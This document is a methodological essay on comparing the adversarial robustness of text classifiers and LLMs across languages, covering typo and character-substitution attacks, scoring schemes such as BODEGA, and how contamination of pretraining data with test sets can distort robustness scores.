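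Chance is a floor on accuracy only when edits are chosen without seeing the classifier's answers. An attack that uses those answers to search for edits can push accuracy well below chance. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) ran TextFooler against BERT, an English encoder, on a two-class film review task. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 6.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Low clean accuracy can therefore distort a comparison in either direction. Random edits barely change the accuracy of a near-chance classifier, which makes it look robust. An attack that searches for damaging edits may fool the same classifier unusually easily, because lucky correct answers tend to have narrow margins. Yu and colleagues measured that margin as the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. In all six models, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter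 of items with the smallest gaps. Chance correction suits random edits, but for a search-based attack it is more informative to compare success rates among items with similar margins.

### Low attack success in models that cannot do the task

Wang and Lin compared defences for encoders on six English datasets and excluded generative LLMs. In their preliminary tests, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B were less accurate than much smaller encoders on unedited text. They argue that reporting a low attack success rate for such a model is misleading, because robustness only matters in a model that does the task well.

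In one of the Polish datasets, models had to classify contract clauses as abusive or acceptable. Mistral-7B was right on 54% of the clauses and Llama-3.1-8B on 45%, so neither classified them well. Across ten kinds of edit, Mistral's attack success rate ran from 1% to 9% and Llama's from 22% to 34%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues count a model as vulnerable to an edit that fools it more than 5% of the time, and by that standard Mistral was not vulnerable to five of the ten. The two models differ here only in how readily they change answers that were little better than guesses.

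Excluding LLMs prevents a comparison of their resistance to attack with that of encoders. It is also unnecessary for newer models that can do the task. A better rule is to report clean accuracy next to every robustness figure and to rank only model-language pairs whose clean accuracy is clearly above the constant-answer baseline.

Overconfidence can also make a model look robust. If a classifier puts almost 100% on every answer, deleting a word barely changes its probabilities, so TextFooler has little to guide its search. Raina and colleagues, whose work Wang and Lin discuss, called this an illusion of robustness and removed it by softening the model's probabilities during training. The same attack will be weaker in languages where the model is more overconfident. A simple check is to apply edits prepared on a different model, since these do not depend on the target's probabilities.

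### Weighing success against meaning

A successful attack on a text that no longer means the same thing proves little. The usual safeguard is a similarity threshold: the attack may use only edits that some automatic scorer rates as close enough to the original. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object that no threshold guarantees that the correct label survives, and that the right value differs between tasks. Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests classifiers that detect misinformation in English. It sets no minimum and makes similarity part of the score. For each text,

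BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changed and 0 if it did not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, and runs from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

1 − (number of single-character changes) / (length of the longer text).

The number of changes is the smallest number of character additions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Suppose an edit changes 4 characters in a 100-character text and the BLEURT score for the pair is 0.90. A successful attack then scores 1 × 0.90 × (1 − 4/100) = 0.86, and a failed one scores 0. If half the attacks succeed with edits like this, the average is 0.43.

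In one example from the benchmark, an attack tried 26 rewordings of a sentence that used a propaganda technique. It succeeded by replacing the opening "Despite" with "Given", which changed the classifier's prediction from propaganda with 95% confidence to not propaganda with 55% confidence. This arguably changes the sentence's meaning, since the opening clause no longer concedes anything, but the sentence is still propaganda. Rewordings used to test a classifier need to preserve the correct label, and preserving meaning is only a proxy for that.

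In experiments on the benchmark, Przybyła and colleagues also fine-tuned LLMs and encoders on the same data and found the newer LLMs often easier to fool. Attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT.

An average of 0.43 can come from many successful attacks that change the text a lot or from a few that change it little, so Przybyła and colleagues also report the three parts separately. Comparisons across languages are harder still because the semantic scorer may be less accurate in languages with less text in its training data. In a study of Indian languages discussed below, the sentence encoder LaBSE rated edited texts in Bodo at about 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the originals, higher than in any of the other 11 languages. Bodo has by far the least text of the twelve. The edits may have changed the meaning less in Bodo, but an encoder with little training in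 a language may also fail to detect such changes. If so, using either a threshold or a BODEGA score would make the attack in Bodo appear to preserve meaning better than it did.

### Why an equal budget is not an equal attack

Most studies equalise attacks by fixing how much of the text they change, for example one letter per word or errors in 10% of the words. The same amount of change can do much more damage in one language than in another.

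Word length is the most obvious difference. In the Indian study's sentiment texts, words average 4.2 characters in Hindi and 8.7 in Malayalam, so one wrong character affects about a quarter of a Hindi word and about a ninth of a Malayalam one. A budget set as a share of words allows different numbers of edits when texts differ in length. The Hindi texts average 30 words and the Malayalam texts 19, so a 10% budget allows three edited words in Hindi and two in Malayalam.

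Languages also differ in how often a small spelling error produces another real word. Leaving the accent off the Polish word for "angle" (kąt) gives the word for "executioner" (kat), and a common misspelling turns "sea" (morze) into "maybe" (może). Yu and colleagues had to exclude several French forms for this reason, such as "d'eux" ("of them"), which becomes "deux" ("two") without its apostrophe. Removing accents in English would change almost nothing. Replacing words is harder in languages with rich morphology, where words change form to mark case, gender or number, because a synonym in the wrong form makes the sentence ungrammatical. The Polish researchers used a word database that lists adjectives in each gender, but many languages have no such database.

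Edits that look similar to a reader can also change a model's input by different amounts, depending on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the pieces the model processes. A typing error can break a common English word, which the tokeniser normally keeps whole, into several odd fragments, while a word already in six fragments may lose only one of them. In the extreme case, the tokeniser of the multilingual encoder mBERT cannot read the script of Odia, an Indian language, and replaces the words with a marker for unknown text. An edit to an Odia word would therefore leave mBERT's input unchanged, and the attack success rate would be close to zero. For this reason, *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2025) gives no mBERT results for Odia.

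Finally, many languages lack the tools that attacks rely on. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks in Bangla, notes that English attacks depend on synonym databases, large paraphrase collections and strong sentence encoders, which are scarce or absent in most languages. LaBSE fills part of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues found no reliable lists of very common words for the Indian languages they studied, so they let their attack change those words too. They also designed edits to grammar and word endings but could not test them properly, because there were no good parsers (programs that analyse sentence structure) for those languages. Lent's 70-language version of TextFooler dropped its grammar check for a similar reason. Using whatever tools each language has makes the attacks differ between languages, while using only the tools that all the languages share makes the attacks cruder everywhere.

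### Sound-alike and look-alike letters in 12 Indian languages

Ghosh and colleagues attacked four encoders by changing single characters. Their attack ranks the words much as TextFooler does, then replaces one character in each word, in that order, until the answer changes. One version substitutes a character that sounds similar, such as a long vowel for a short one, another substitutes one that looks similar, and a third substitutes a random character of the same type.

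The table gives the sentiment accuracy of IndicBERTv2, an encoder built for Indian languages, in eight of the twelve languages. Hindi, Punjabi and Marathi are Indo-Aryan, Bodo is Sino-Tibetan, and the other four are Dravidian.

| Language | Characters per word | Clean | Sound-alike attack | Look-alike attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.2 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Punjabi | 4.2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
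| Marathi | 5.6 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Bodo | 5.8 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Telugu | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Kannada | 7.7 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Tamil | 7.9 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Malayalam | 8.7 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Under the look-alike attack, the model kept more accuracy in ten of the other eleven languages than in Hindi, which has the most digital text of the twelve. Clean accuracy was high enough to rule out a floor effect, but the difference may come from word and text length rather than from how much digital text each language has. The largest advantages are in the Dravidian languages, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that long words explain them, because one changed character matters less in a long word. Shorter texts probably help too. The attack tried about 37 edits per text in Hindi and 22 in Malayalam, because the Malayalam texts had fewer words to try.

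The sound-alike attack supports this interpretation. Longer words contain more characters that have a sound-alike, so the attack had about four candidates per word in the Dravidian languages and fewer than three in Hindi. With these extra candidates, the Dravidian advantage almost disappeared. Word length cannot explain every difference, since Punjabi words are as short as Hindi ones and the model still did better in Punjabi than in Hindi under the look-alike attack. The model had its lowest accuracy under both attacks in Bodo, the language with the least text.

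Ghosh and colleagues also had three native speakers per language label 50 original and 50 edited texts in Hindi and Bengali. They played the sound-alike versions to them as audio. These are the shares of labels the speakers got right:

| Attack | Hindi, original | Hindi, edited | Bengali, original | Bengali, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Look-alike | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
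| Random | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

Random edits lowered the Hindi speakers' accuracy by 8 points and the Bengali speakers' by 30. Fifty texts is a small sample, but a gap of that size is unlikely to be all noise. The model's accuracy after the random attack was 0.20 in Hindi and 0.19 in Bengali. The Bengali attack was much harsher, judged by its effect on people, so these similar scores do not mean that the model is equally robust in both languages.

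### Keyboard errors in 12 languages

MulTypo, the program presented in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, first released in October 2025, imitates slips on a physical keyboard. The user sets an error rate, for example one error for every ten words. The program picks a word, favouring longer ones in proportion to the square root of their length, and then a position in it, never the first letter. It makes one of four changes:

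- it replaces a letter with its left or right neighbour on that language's keyboard
- it adds a stray letter
- it deletes a letter
- it swaps two adjacent letters if a typist would use different hands for them

Added letters make up about 15% of the errors, and each of the other types makes up about 28%. After adding an error to a word, the program halves that word's chance of getting another, and it repeats the process until it reaches the set error rate. It leaves numbers alone, whether written as digits or words, so that an error does not change the answer to a maths problem.

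At least 15 people per language judged whether the errors in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences had MulTypo errors and half had errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Of the 15 MulTypo sentences, raters judged an average of 10.0 natural in English and 9.4 in Hindi, but only 6.1 in Tamil and 6.0 in Arabic. In Arabic, the ratings for the two kinds of error did not measurably differ. MulTypo thus imitates human errors less well in some languages than in others. The ratings also vary in quality, since 9 of the 15 Georgian raters were not fluent in Georgian. Raters judged only naturalness, and an error that looks natural can still make a word unreadable.

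The next table gives the relative drop in score, in percent, when the text has one error for every ten words. Each figure is an average across reading comprehension, exam questions, maths, translation and inference (XNLI). A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
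| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

English is the most robust language in the Gemma and OLMo families. The researchers conclude that this is also true of Qwen, but there French lost 2.3 points less than English, German 1.6 less, Russian 0.9 less and Arabic 0.1 less. Russian did badly in two of the three families despite its large amount of text, which the researchers attribute to its script.

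The averages are not fully comparable because the languages were not all tested on the same tasks. Bengali was not tested on XNLI, the task where errors reduced performance least, and Greek was not tested on maths, where they reduced it most. This difference alone could explain some of the gap between Greek and Bengali.

OLMo's small loss in Bengali is probably a floor effect. The OLMo models were trained mostly on English text, and their average Bengali score before any errors were added was 20.3, which guessing on the multiple-choice questions could largely explain. Qwen started at 38.3 and lost three times as large a share of its score. Judged by relative drop alone, the models that are worse at Bengali appear more robust.

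### One set of edits for every model

Chrabąszcz and colleagues took an approach in Polish that needed less computation. They fine-tuned a small encoder on each task as a proxy for the LLMs they wanted to test. They used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the proxy's answer, then edited the 1 to 10 most important words and gave the same edited texts to every LLM.

This is practical for comparing languages because it works on prompted LLMs that return a word but no probabilities, and because a model's overconfidence cannot block the search. It is less suitable for comparing LLMs with encoders, because edits aimed at an encoder's weak points may hurt other encoders more than LLMs. The researchers also acknowledge that editing the most important words could make a text unintelligible to people, in which case a wrong answer would be weak evidence of a flaw in the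 model.

The table gives attack success rates for the proxy itself, averaged over the datasets. These rates depend heavily on the kind of edit and its strength.

| Edit | 1 word | 2 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing accents | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Related word | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| Stray space | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.136 | 0.218 |
| Keyboard error | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
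| Scanning error | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.182 | 0.253 |

Ten words with missing accents did less harm than one word with a keyboard error. A study that tested Polish with missing accents and English with keyboard errors would therefore make Polish look very robust. The LLM results average over the number of edited words, so they don't show whether a model fails after a few words are edited or only after many.

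The French study by Yu and colleagues, from October 2026, is the most carefully controlled of these, though it covers only one language. The researchers made a lightly edited and a heavily edited version of each of 4,200 original texts, drawn from seven tasks. The heavy version keeps every edit in the light one and adds more, so a difference in results between them cannot come from editing two unrelated sets of words. Light editing changed about 5% of the words and heavy editing 10%. These rates were halved for apostrophe edits because fewer words have an apostrophe. The program rejected keyboard errors that spelled another common French word.

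Two LLMs screened every text for edits that changed the correct answer. Three people with at least upper-intermediate French then checked a random 5% of the originals and their edited versions, along with the doubtful cases. They agreed almost perfectly, and the researchers replaced only four of the 4,200 sets.

These carefully checked edits had small effects. Heavy editing lowered the six models' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points overall, and keyboard errors alone lowered it by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy under heavy keyboard errors than under light ones. With effects this small, a comparison at a single editing strength can easily give the wrong order. The predicted probabilities were more sensitive to editing than the answers. In every model, the overall error in these probabilities grew from light to heavy editing, even when accuracy hardly changed.

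### A procedure for comparing languages

The most important step in comparing languages is to match the attacks by how much they damage the text for readers, which none of these studies did. The following procedure adds this step and combines what each study did well.

1. Choose edits that people who write the language recognise. Missing accents are an everyday error in French and meaningless in English, so the list may differ between languages. Native speakers should judge a sample, and the report should say how many were fluent. A good rating for naturalness in English does not carry over to Arabic.

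2. Check that the labels survive. Speakers label original and edited texts in mixed order without knowing which are which. They need to see the originals because people disagree with some labels even on clean text. If most speakers give an edited text a different label from its original, it leaves the test. This rule has to cover every edited text, including those that failed to fool the model. Removing only the successful ones would make the model look more robust than it is.

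3. Equalise the damage. Edit the texts at several rates, measure how much accuracy the readers lose at each, and compare the model across languages at rates that cost readers the same.

The third step can reverse a result. In this invented example, the figures are points of accuracy lost:

| Words edited | Readers, language A | Model, language A | Readers, language B | Model, language B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
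| 5% | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 25 | 6 | 13 |

Editing 10% of the words lowers human readers' scores by 6 points in language A but only 3 in language B, so the model's smaller loss in B (7 points, against 12 in A) doesn't show that it is more robust there. When 20% of the words in B are edited, readers lose 6 points, as they did in A, and the model loses 13, about the same as in A. Measuring a reader loss of a few points takes several hundred texts per language. If that is too expensive, ratings of how easy each text is to read are a cheaper substitute, provided that speakers of both languages use the scale in the same way.

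4. Use several kinds of attack. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that detect LLM-written text, compares eight attacks in several languages. Average F1 ranged from 39% under the most damaging attack to 58% under the mildest, but only from 41% in Russian to 47% in Chinese. The choice of attack mattered about three times as much as the language. Scores also varied more between attacks in Chinese and Arabic than in the Indo-European languages, so a single attack is a worse guide there. A reasonable minimum is one set of fixed edits, one searching attack on letters and one on words.

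5. Count the queries. A query is one edited version that the attack tries on the classifier. BODEGA sets no limit but records the average, because real systems differ in how many attempts they allow. For comparing languages, the same limit should apply to all of them, with the average number used reported for each. Longer texts and words with more possible substitutes give an attack more to try, and the count makes that visible.

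6. Plot accuracy against attack strength, with one curve per language, the readers' loss on the horizontal axis and the constant-answer baseline as a flat line. A curve that starts close to the baseline shows a floor effect at a glance. If two curves cross, neither language is simply the more robust one, and the report should say at what strength the order changes.

The plot should show each language's clean accuracy because it can determine the ranking. When Ioannou and colleagues attacked Gemini on XNLI, its accuracies after the attack were so similar across languages that ranking the languages by size of drop mostly ranked them by clean accuracy.

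### Errors that the model has met before

Even when errors are matched across languages by how much they hinder human readers, a model may have seen the errors in one language more often during pretraining than those in another. The MulTypo paper found that keyboard errors lowered Qwen3-4B's scores less than random errors did, and it suggests that pretraining text already contains many typos like those people make.

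Their evidence for this is mixed. They found a clear difference in reading comprehension and maths but no reliable one on XNLI, the task most like ordinary text classification. In a separate test with a Gemma model in four languages, they also inserted real errors from Wikipedia's edit history. At the highest error rate, the maths score was 38.8 with MulTypo errors, 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with random ones. Real errors should be at least as familiar as simulated ones, so familiarity cannot explain most of the gap between MulTypo and random errors. However, some of the Wikipedia replacements change a word's meaning, and MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which may have raised its maths score.

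A direct test would insert natural and random errors that are equally hard for people to read into text in each language, and compare how much more the random ones reduce the model's performance. If familiarity with natural errors matters, the difference should be largest in languages with a lot of informal text online. English has the most, so exposure to common typing errors would tend to make models look more robust in English. Such exposure is therefore a poor explanation for greater robustness in a lower-resource language, and a study that finds this advantage with natural typing errors may even underestimate it.

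## How test material reaches pretraining data, and what it does to a robustness score

A model's pretraining data may include the test texts, as well as the kinds of errors that testers add to them. Most simply, the texts can come from a public test file, with its labels, on a site such as GitHub. The same sentences can also appear without the file, in the article or book that the test's makers took them from, in a translation, or as stray passages in a corpus nominally in another language.

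### Stray text and translated text

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over the lines of six corpora used to train English models. They estimated that each corpus contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens (words or word fragments). These were small shares of the text, for example 0.78% of the training text for RoBERTa, an English encoder. They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, and a few paired an English phrase with its translation, but in one corpus 55 of the 200 were English lines that the classifier had mislabeled.

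RoBERTa was better at labelling parts of speech in non-English languages that appeared more in its training text, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 before fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the model on purely English text. Still, a researcher cannot assume that an "English" model's training text contains no Hindi test material and use the model as an unexposed baseline.

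Stray text is a bigger problem when text in a large language ends up in a small language's corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. They note that when a small language has a large relative, the relative's text sometimes makes up more than 90% of what a language classifier assigns to the small one. They added a filter for this, but older corpora may not have been filtered in the same way.

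Machine translation now adds far more text than such accidents do. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages to make pretraining data. Its Maltese text is 182 times the size of the largest comparable collection of native Maltese text. If one of the English documents contains a test item or its source passage, the translated corpus may contain it in 36 more languages, and a search for the English wording will not find any of the translations.

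Idahl and colleagues judged the risk low and did not filter test material out of the released corpus. However, they trained models with and without filtering the English source, and conclude that copied test items do not explain why models trained on the translations score higher on benchmarks. That experiment measured accuracy and did not include attacks. They also found that the documents closest in meaning to a typical benchmark item tend to include more translated than native ones, so exposure to related text can rise even when the corpus contains no test items.

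Many multilingual benchmarks are translations. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of dataset-language combinations consisted of text translated from English. A model could have been trained on the English originals before being tested on the translations.

### Where SIB-200 and Taxi1500 come from

The two test sets in Lent's 70-language study illustrate different routes into pretraining data. *SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds on FLORES-200, a set of English sentences that professional translators had put into about 200 languages to test machine translation. The sentences come from three Wikimedia projects, Wikinews, Wikijunior (children's books) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Four English speakers labeled the 2,009 public sentences by topic. The researchers kept 1,004 of them, in seven classes, and applied each English label to that sentence's translations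 in 204 other languages and dialects.

Ma, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *Taxi1500*, did much the same with 1,077 verses of the New Testament, chosen because it is the only part of the Bible translated into many small languages. Crowd workers labelled each verse ten times in English, and the researchers then applied the majority label to the verse with the same number in the other languages.

| | SIB-200 | Taxi1500 |
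|---|---|---|
| English text | Wikimedia articles | an existing Bible translation |
| Text in other languages | new translations, written for FLORES-200 | existing Bible translations |
| Where web crawlers can find the text in a small language | copies of the FLORES-200 or SIB-200 files | Bible websites, as well as the test files |
| Where they can find labels | SIB-200 files; FLORES-200 also lists a topic for each source article | Taxi1500 files |

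Translators wrote the Kyrgyz sentences in SIB-200 for FLORES, so ordinary Kyrgyz web pages cannot have exposed a model to them. The Kyrgyz verses in Taxi1500, however, were probably online long before anyone labelled them. Ma and colleagues took part of the Bible text for Taxi1500 from a collection whose two main sources were the websites png.bible and ebible.org. Both sites are on the list of Bible domains that Penedo and colleagues compiled from the small-language parts of their corpus.

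XLM-R is older than FLORES, so its pretraining data could have included the Bible verses in Kyrgyz or Telugu but not the SIB-200 sentences. Exposure to test text is therefore one possible reason, along with task difficulty and noise, why the smaller languages did relatively better on Bible text in Lent's results.

The English side of SIB-200 is much more exposed. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, searched 325 billion tokens of public pretraining text for items from several translation tests. They discarded an item if a single matching passage covered more than 70% of the original sentence or its translation. They discarded 900 of the 3,036 FLORES items that pair English with Achinese, Wolof or Yoruba. The corpus included almost no text in those three languages, so the matches were probably on the English side. The total would be 900 if the same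 300 English sentences matched in all three pairs, in which case roughly 30% of these English sentences were in ordinary pretraining data. A match does not show whether the sentence came from a FLORES file or from the original article.

### Why scarce text raises the risk

The test and the training corpus for a very small language may draw on the same few websites, whereas in a large language a few thousand test sentences are a tiny share of the billions in the corpus. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them (about 70%), more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Some of these corpora contain fewer than 20 documents. Biblical text is so common partly because little else is online in these languages. The language classifier was also trained on Bible translations for many of them, often the only clean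 text available, so it recognizes only a narrow range of text in them.

The 70% figure describes the smallest languages and should not be applied to every language a study labels low-resource. FineWeb2 has about 397 million words of Kyrgyz, one of the low-resource languages in Lent's main comparison. A complete Bible has fewer than a million words, so each copy would make up at most about 0.25% of the Kyrgyz text. Telugu, Marathi and Malayalam have even more text. The figure also does not cover SIB-200's sources, because the researchers' list of Wikimedia domains omits Wikinews and Wikivoyage.

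The number of times a text appears in training also matters, because each repetition makes it easier to memorise. Developers of multilingual models commonly repeat text in languages with little data so that it is not vastly outnumbered by text in larger languages. Penedo and colleagues remove near-identical pages, then recommend repeating some of the remaining ones up to ten times, depending on how many copies each page had and how good pages with a similar number of copies tend to be.

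Exposure is more serious when a language has few tests. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 48 of 219 languages appeared in only one dataset. Low-resource languages were typically tested on one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the best-resourced languages. If the only test in a language was in a model's pretraining data, there is no other result to check the score against.

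It is unclear whether models memorise more in languages with less text. In *Shared Path*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 95 languages in two model families, mGPT and mT5. They sampled up to 50,000 passages per language from the training data. For mGPT, they gave the model the start of each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 15 tokens exactly. The largest mGPT model did so for only 1.56% of passages, and the others for less than 1%.

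In the mGPT model that they analysed most closely, the rate of exact reproduction was almost unrelated to the amount of training text in a language, with a correlation of −0.13. Luo and colleagues then compared only languages that the model represents in similar ways. If mᵢ is the memorisation rate of language i and tᵢ its number of training tokens, their coefficient is

ρ = Σ (mᵢ − mⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / √[Σ (mᵢ − mⱼ)² × Σ (tᵢ − tⱼ)²],

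where each sum runs over the pairs of similar languages. A negative value means that the language with less text tends to have the higher rate. The coefficient was −0.24 for exact reproduction and −0.56 for a measure based on the probability that the model gives to the true continuation.

Luo and colleagues conclude that, among similar languages, those with less training text are memorised more, but their evidence is mixed. For exact reproduction, the three mT5 models had coefficients between −0.15 and 0.12. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "similar" separately for each model, which could make a pattern easier to find, although they report the same trend at other cut-offs. They sampled passages at random, so the results do not show how well models memorise a verse that appears on dozens of sites. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*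 (2025) cites a more extreme case, in which translation models for very small languages mainly retrieved passages from their training data.

### Training on a translated test

Training on a test item in one language can raise a model's score on that item in another. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used the LLM LLaMA3-8B to translate three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages. They continued pretraining two models on one translated test at a time until the models had largely memorised it, then tested them on the English original. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the seven languages. The last column is for models trained on the English test itself.

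| Model and test | Before | Spanish | French | Chinese | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 71.1 | 68.1 | 98.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC Challenge (science) | 60.8 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 56.2 | 46.2 | 91.6 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MathQA (maths) | 42.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 86.6 | 81.7 | 97.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, MMLU | 60.1 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 67.9 | 62.0 | 97.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, ARC Challenge | 64.2 | 63.7 | 69.4 | 84.0 | 52.6 | 97.0 |
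| Qwen1.5-7B, MathQA | 39.0 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 95.6 |

The gains were largest in maths, perhaps because numbers look the same after translation. On MMLU, they ranged from 1 to 17 points across all seven languages, although Yao and colleagues give a range of 5 to 10 points in their text. On ARC Challenge, accuracy fell in 7 of the 14 cases, which Yao and colleagues attribute to poor translations.

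The experiment shows that transfer is possible, but it is a poor guide to how large the transfer usually is, because the models saw the test in concentrated form at the very end of training. All seven languages are well resourced, and the experiment tested transfer only from them into English. Uppadhyay and colleagues describe the result as English exposure raising scores in other languages, which Yao and colleagues did not test. That direction matters more for comparisons involving lower-resource languages, because the English version of a test usually has the most copies online. The Arabic study *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* uses transfer between languages as a possible sign of exposure.

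### Test data planted during pretraining

Kocyigit and colleagues simulated ordinary exposure more closely. They removed the test items that their search had found, then trained two clean baseline models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the 325 billion tokens. For each experiment, they went back to an earlier stage of a baseline's training, mixed test items into the remaining data and finished the training as before. The exposed model and its baseline therefore shared a starting point and almost all of their training text. Across about 40 such conditions, they varied whether they added the source sentence, its translation or both, how many copies they added (1, 10 or 100), and when they added them.

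The score is BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the wording of a translation overlaps with a reference. From German into English, the 8-billion-parameter baseline scored 33.6. These are the scores after exposure late in training:

| Material added | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| German sentence only | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| English translation only | 33.9 | 34.7 | 35.7 |
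| Both, laid out as in the test | 37.2 | 42.6 | 47.6 |

Test scores rose substantially when the pretraining data contained both the source texts and their translations, but little when it contained only one of the two. The largest inflation was 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Very little of it came from better translation. For English to German, including 100 copies of each source text and its translation raised the score by 16.6 points on the exposed test but by 2.1 on a newer test absent from the pretraining data.

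When models saw the test material early in training, the gain faded as training continued. Exposure spread evenly through training left the largest lasting effect. Developers shuffle their training text, so exposure from real web data resembles this even spread.

The planted items made little difference for the three languages that were almost absent from the corpus. Even with 100 copies, BLEU went from 0.1 to 0.7 for Achinese, from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof and from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba. A model apparently needs some proficiency in a language before exposure to test items in that language can raise its score. For the other languages, the gains were larger when translating out of English, where the baselines were weaker, than into English. The risk may therefore be greatest in languages in which a model is moderately proficient.

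The developers of Bloomz, a multilingual LLM, included FLORES in its fine-tuning data. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* reports BLEU scores of 40 to 90 for Bloomz when it translated FLORES sentences into languages including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. It scored close to zero on two other tests from English into these three languages, so its apparent ability to translate into them was almost entirely recall. It scored close to zero even on FLORES when translating into Bambara, Fon and Kikuyu, three much smaller languages.

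Pretraining a classifier on a text with its label is roughly like pretraining a translation model on both sides of a sentence pair, and pretraining it on the text alone is roughly like using only one side. By that analogy, Bible verses and Wikinews articles in the pretraining data should affect a score less than a copy of the SIB-200 file, which includes the labels. The analogy is loose, since a translation model has to produce a whole sentence and a classifier only a label.

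### Which way exposure pushes the score

Inflated accuracy on unedited items is the familiar effect of contamination. The effect on a robustness score can go either way. Suppose the model has memorised a share m of the test items. Let aₘ be its clean accuracy on those items and sₘ the attack success rate on them, and let aᵤ and sᵤ be the same quantities for the other items. The measured attack success rate is then

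S = [m·aₘ·sₘ + (1 − m)·aᵤ·sᵤ] / [m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aᵤ].

Take an invented test of 1,000 items. The model has memorised 300 and gets 98% of them right, or 294. It gets 65% of the other 700 right, or 455, and the attack overturns 40% of those answers, or 182. Everything now depends on the memorised items:

- If recall survives most edits and the attack overturns only 10% of the 294 answers, the measured rate is (29 + 182) / 749 = 0.28.
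- If recall depends on the exact wording and the attack overturns 60%, the measured rate is (176 + 182) / 749 = 0.48.

The true attack success rate on unseen items is 0.40 in both cases. Memorised items make up 30% of the test but 39% of the answers attacked, because the model gets a larger share of them right than of unseen items. They therefore affect the measured success rate more than they would in proportion to their share of the test.

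The 60% figure is the share of right answers the model would lose on memorised items if a single edit destroyed recall completely. It would then treat a memorised item like any other edited text and get 39% right (60% of 65%), down from 98%. So 0.48 is roughly the highest value that 30% memorisation can produce here, unless having seen an item in training makes the model worse at the edited version than if it had never seen it.

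| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Absolute drop | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing memorised | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 30% memorised, recall survives most edits | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 30% memorised, edits destroy recall | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

In the last row, accuracy under attack is the same as for a model with no exposure, because the attack removes the advantage that exposure gave.

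The two measures of damage can also move in opposite directions. If the attack overturns 35% of the memorised answers, the attack success rate falls slightly, from 0.40 to 0.38, while the absolute drop rises from 0.26 to 0.28. Exposure makes a correct answer slightly less likely to be overturned, but it also increases the number of correct answers that the attack can overturn. Researchers who report only one measure could therefore conclude that exposure either improved or reduced robustness, depending on which measure they chose.

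Now suppose the model is equally robust in English and in language L on unseen items, and has memorised 30% of the test in only one of them. These would be the measured attack success rates:

| Where the model met the test | Recall survives most edits | Edits destroy recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | English 0.28, L 0.40: L looks weaker | English 0.48, L 0.40: L looks more robust |
| L | English 0.40, L 0.28: L looks more robust | English 0.40, L 0.48: L looks weaker |

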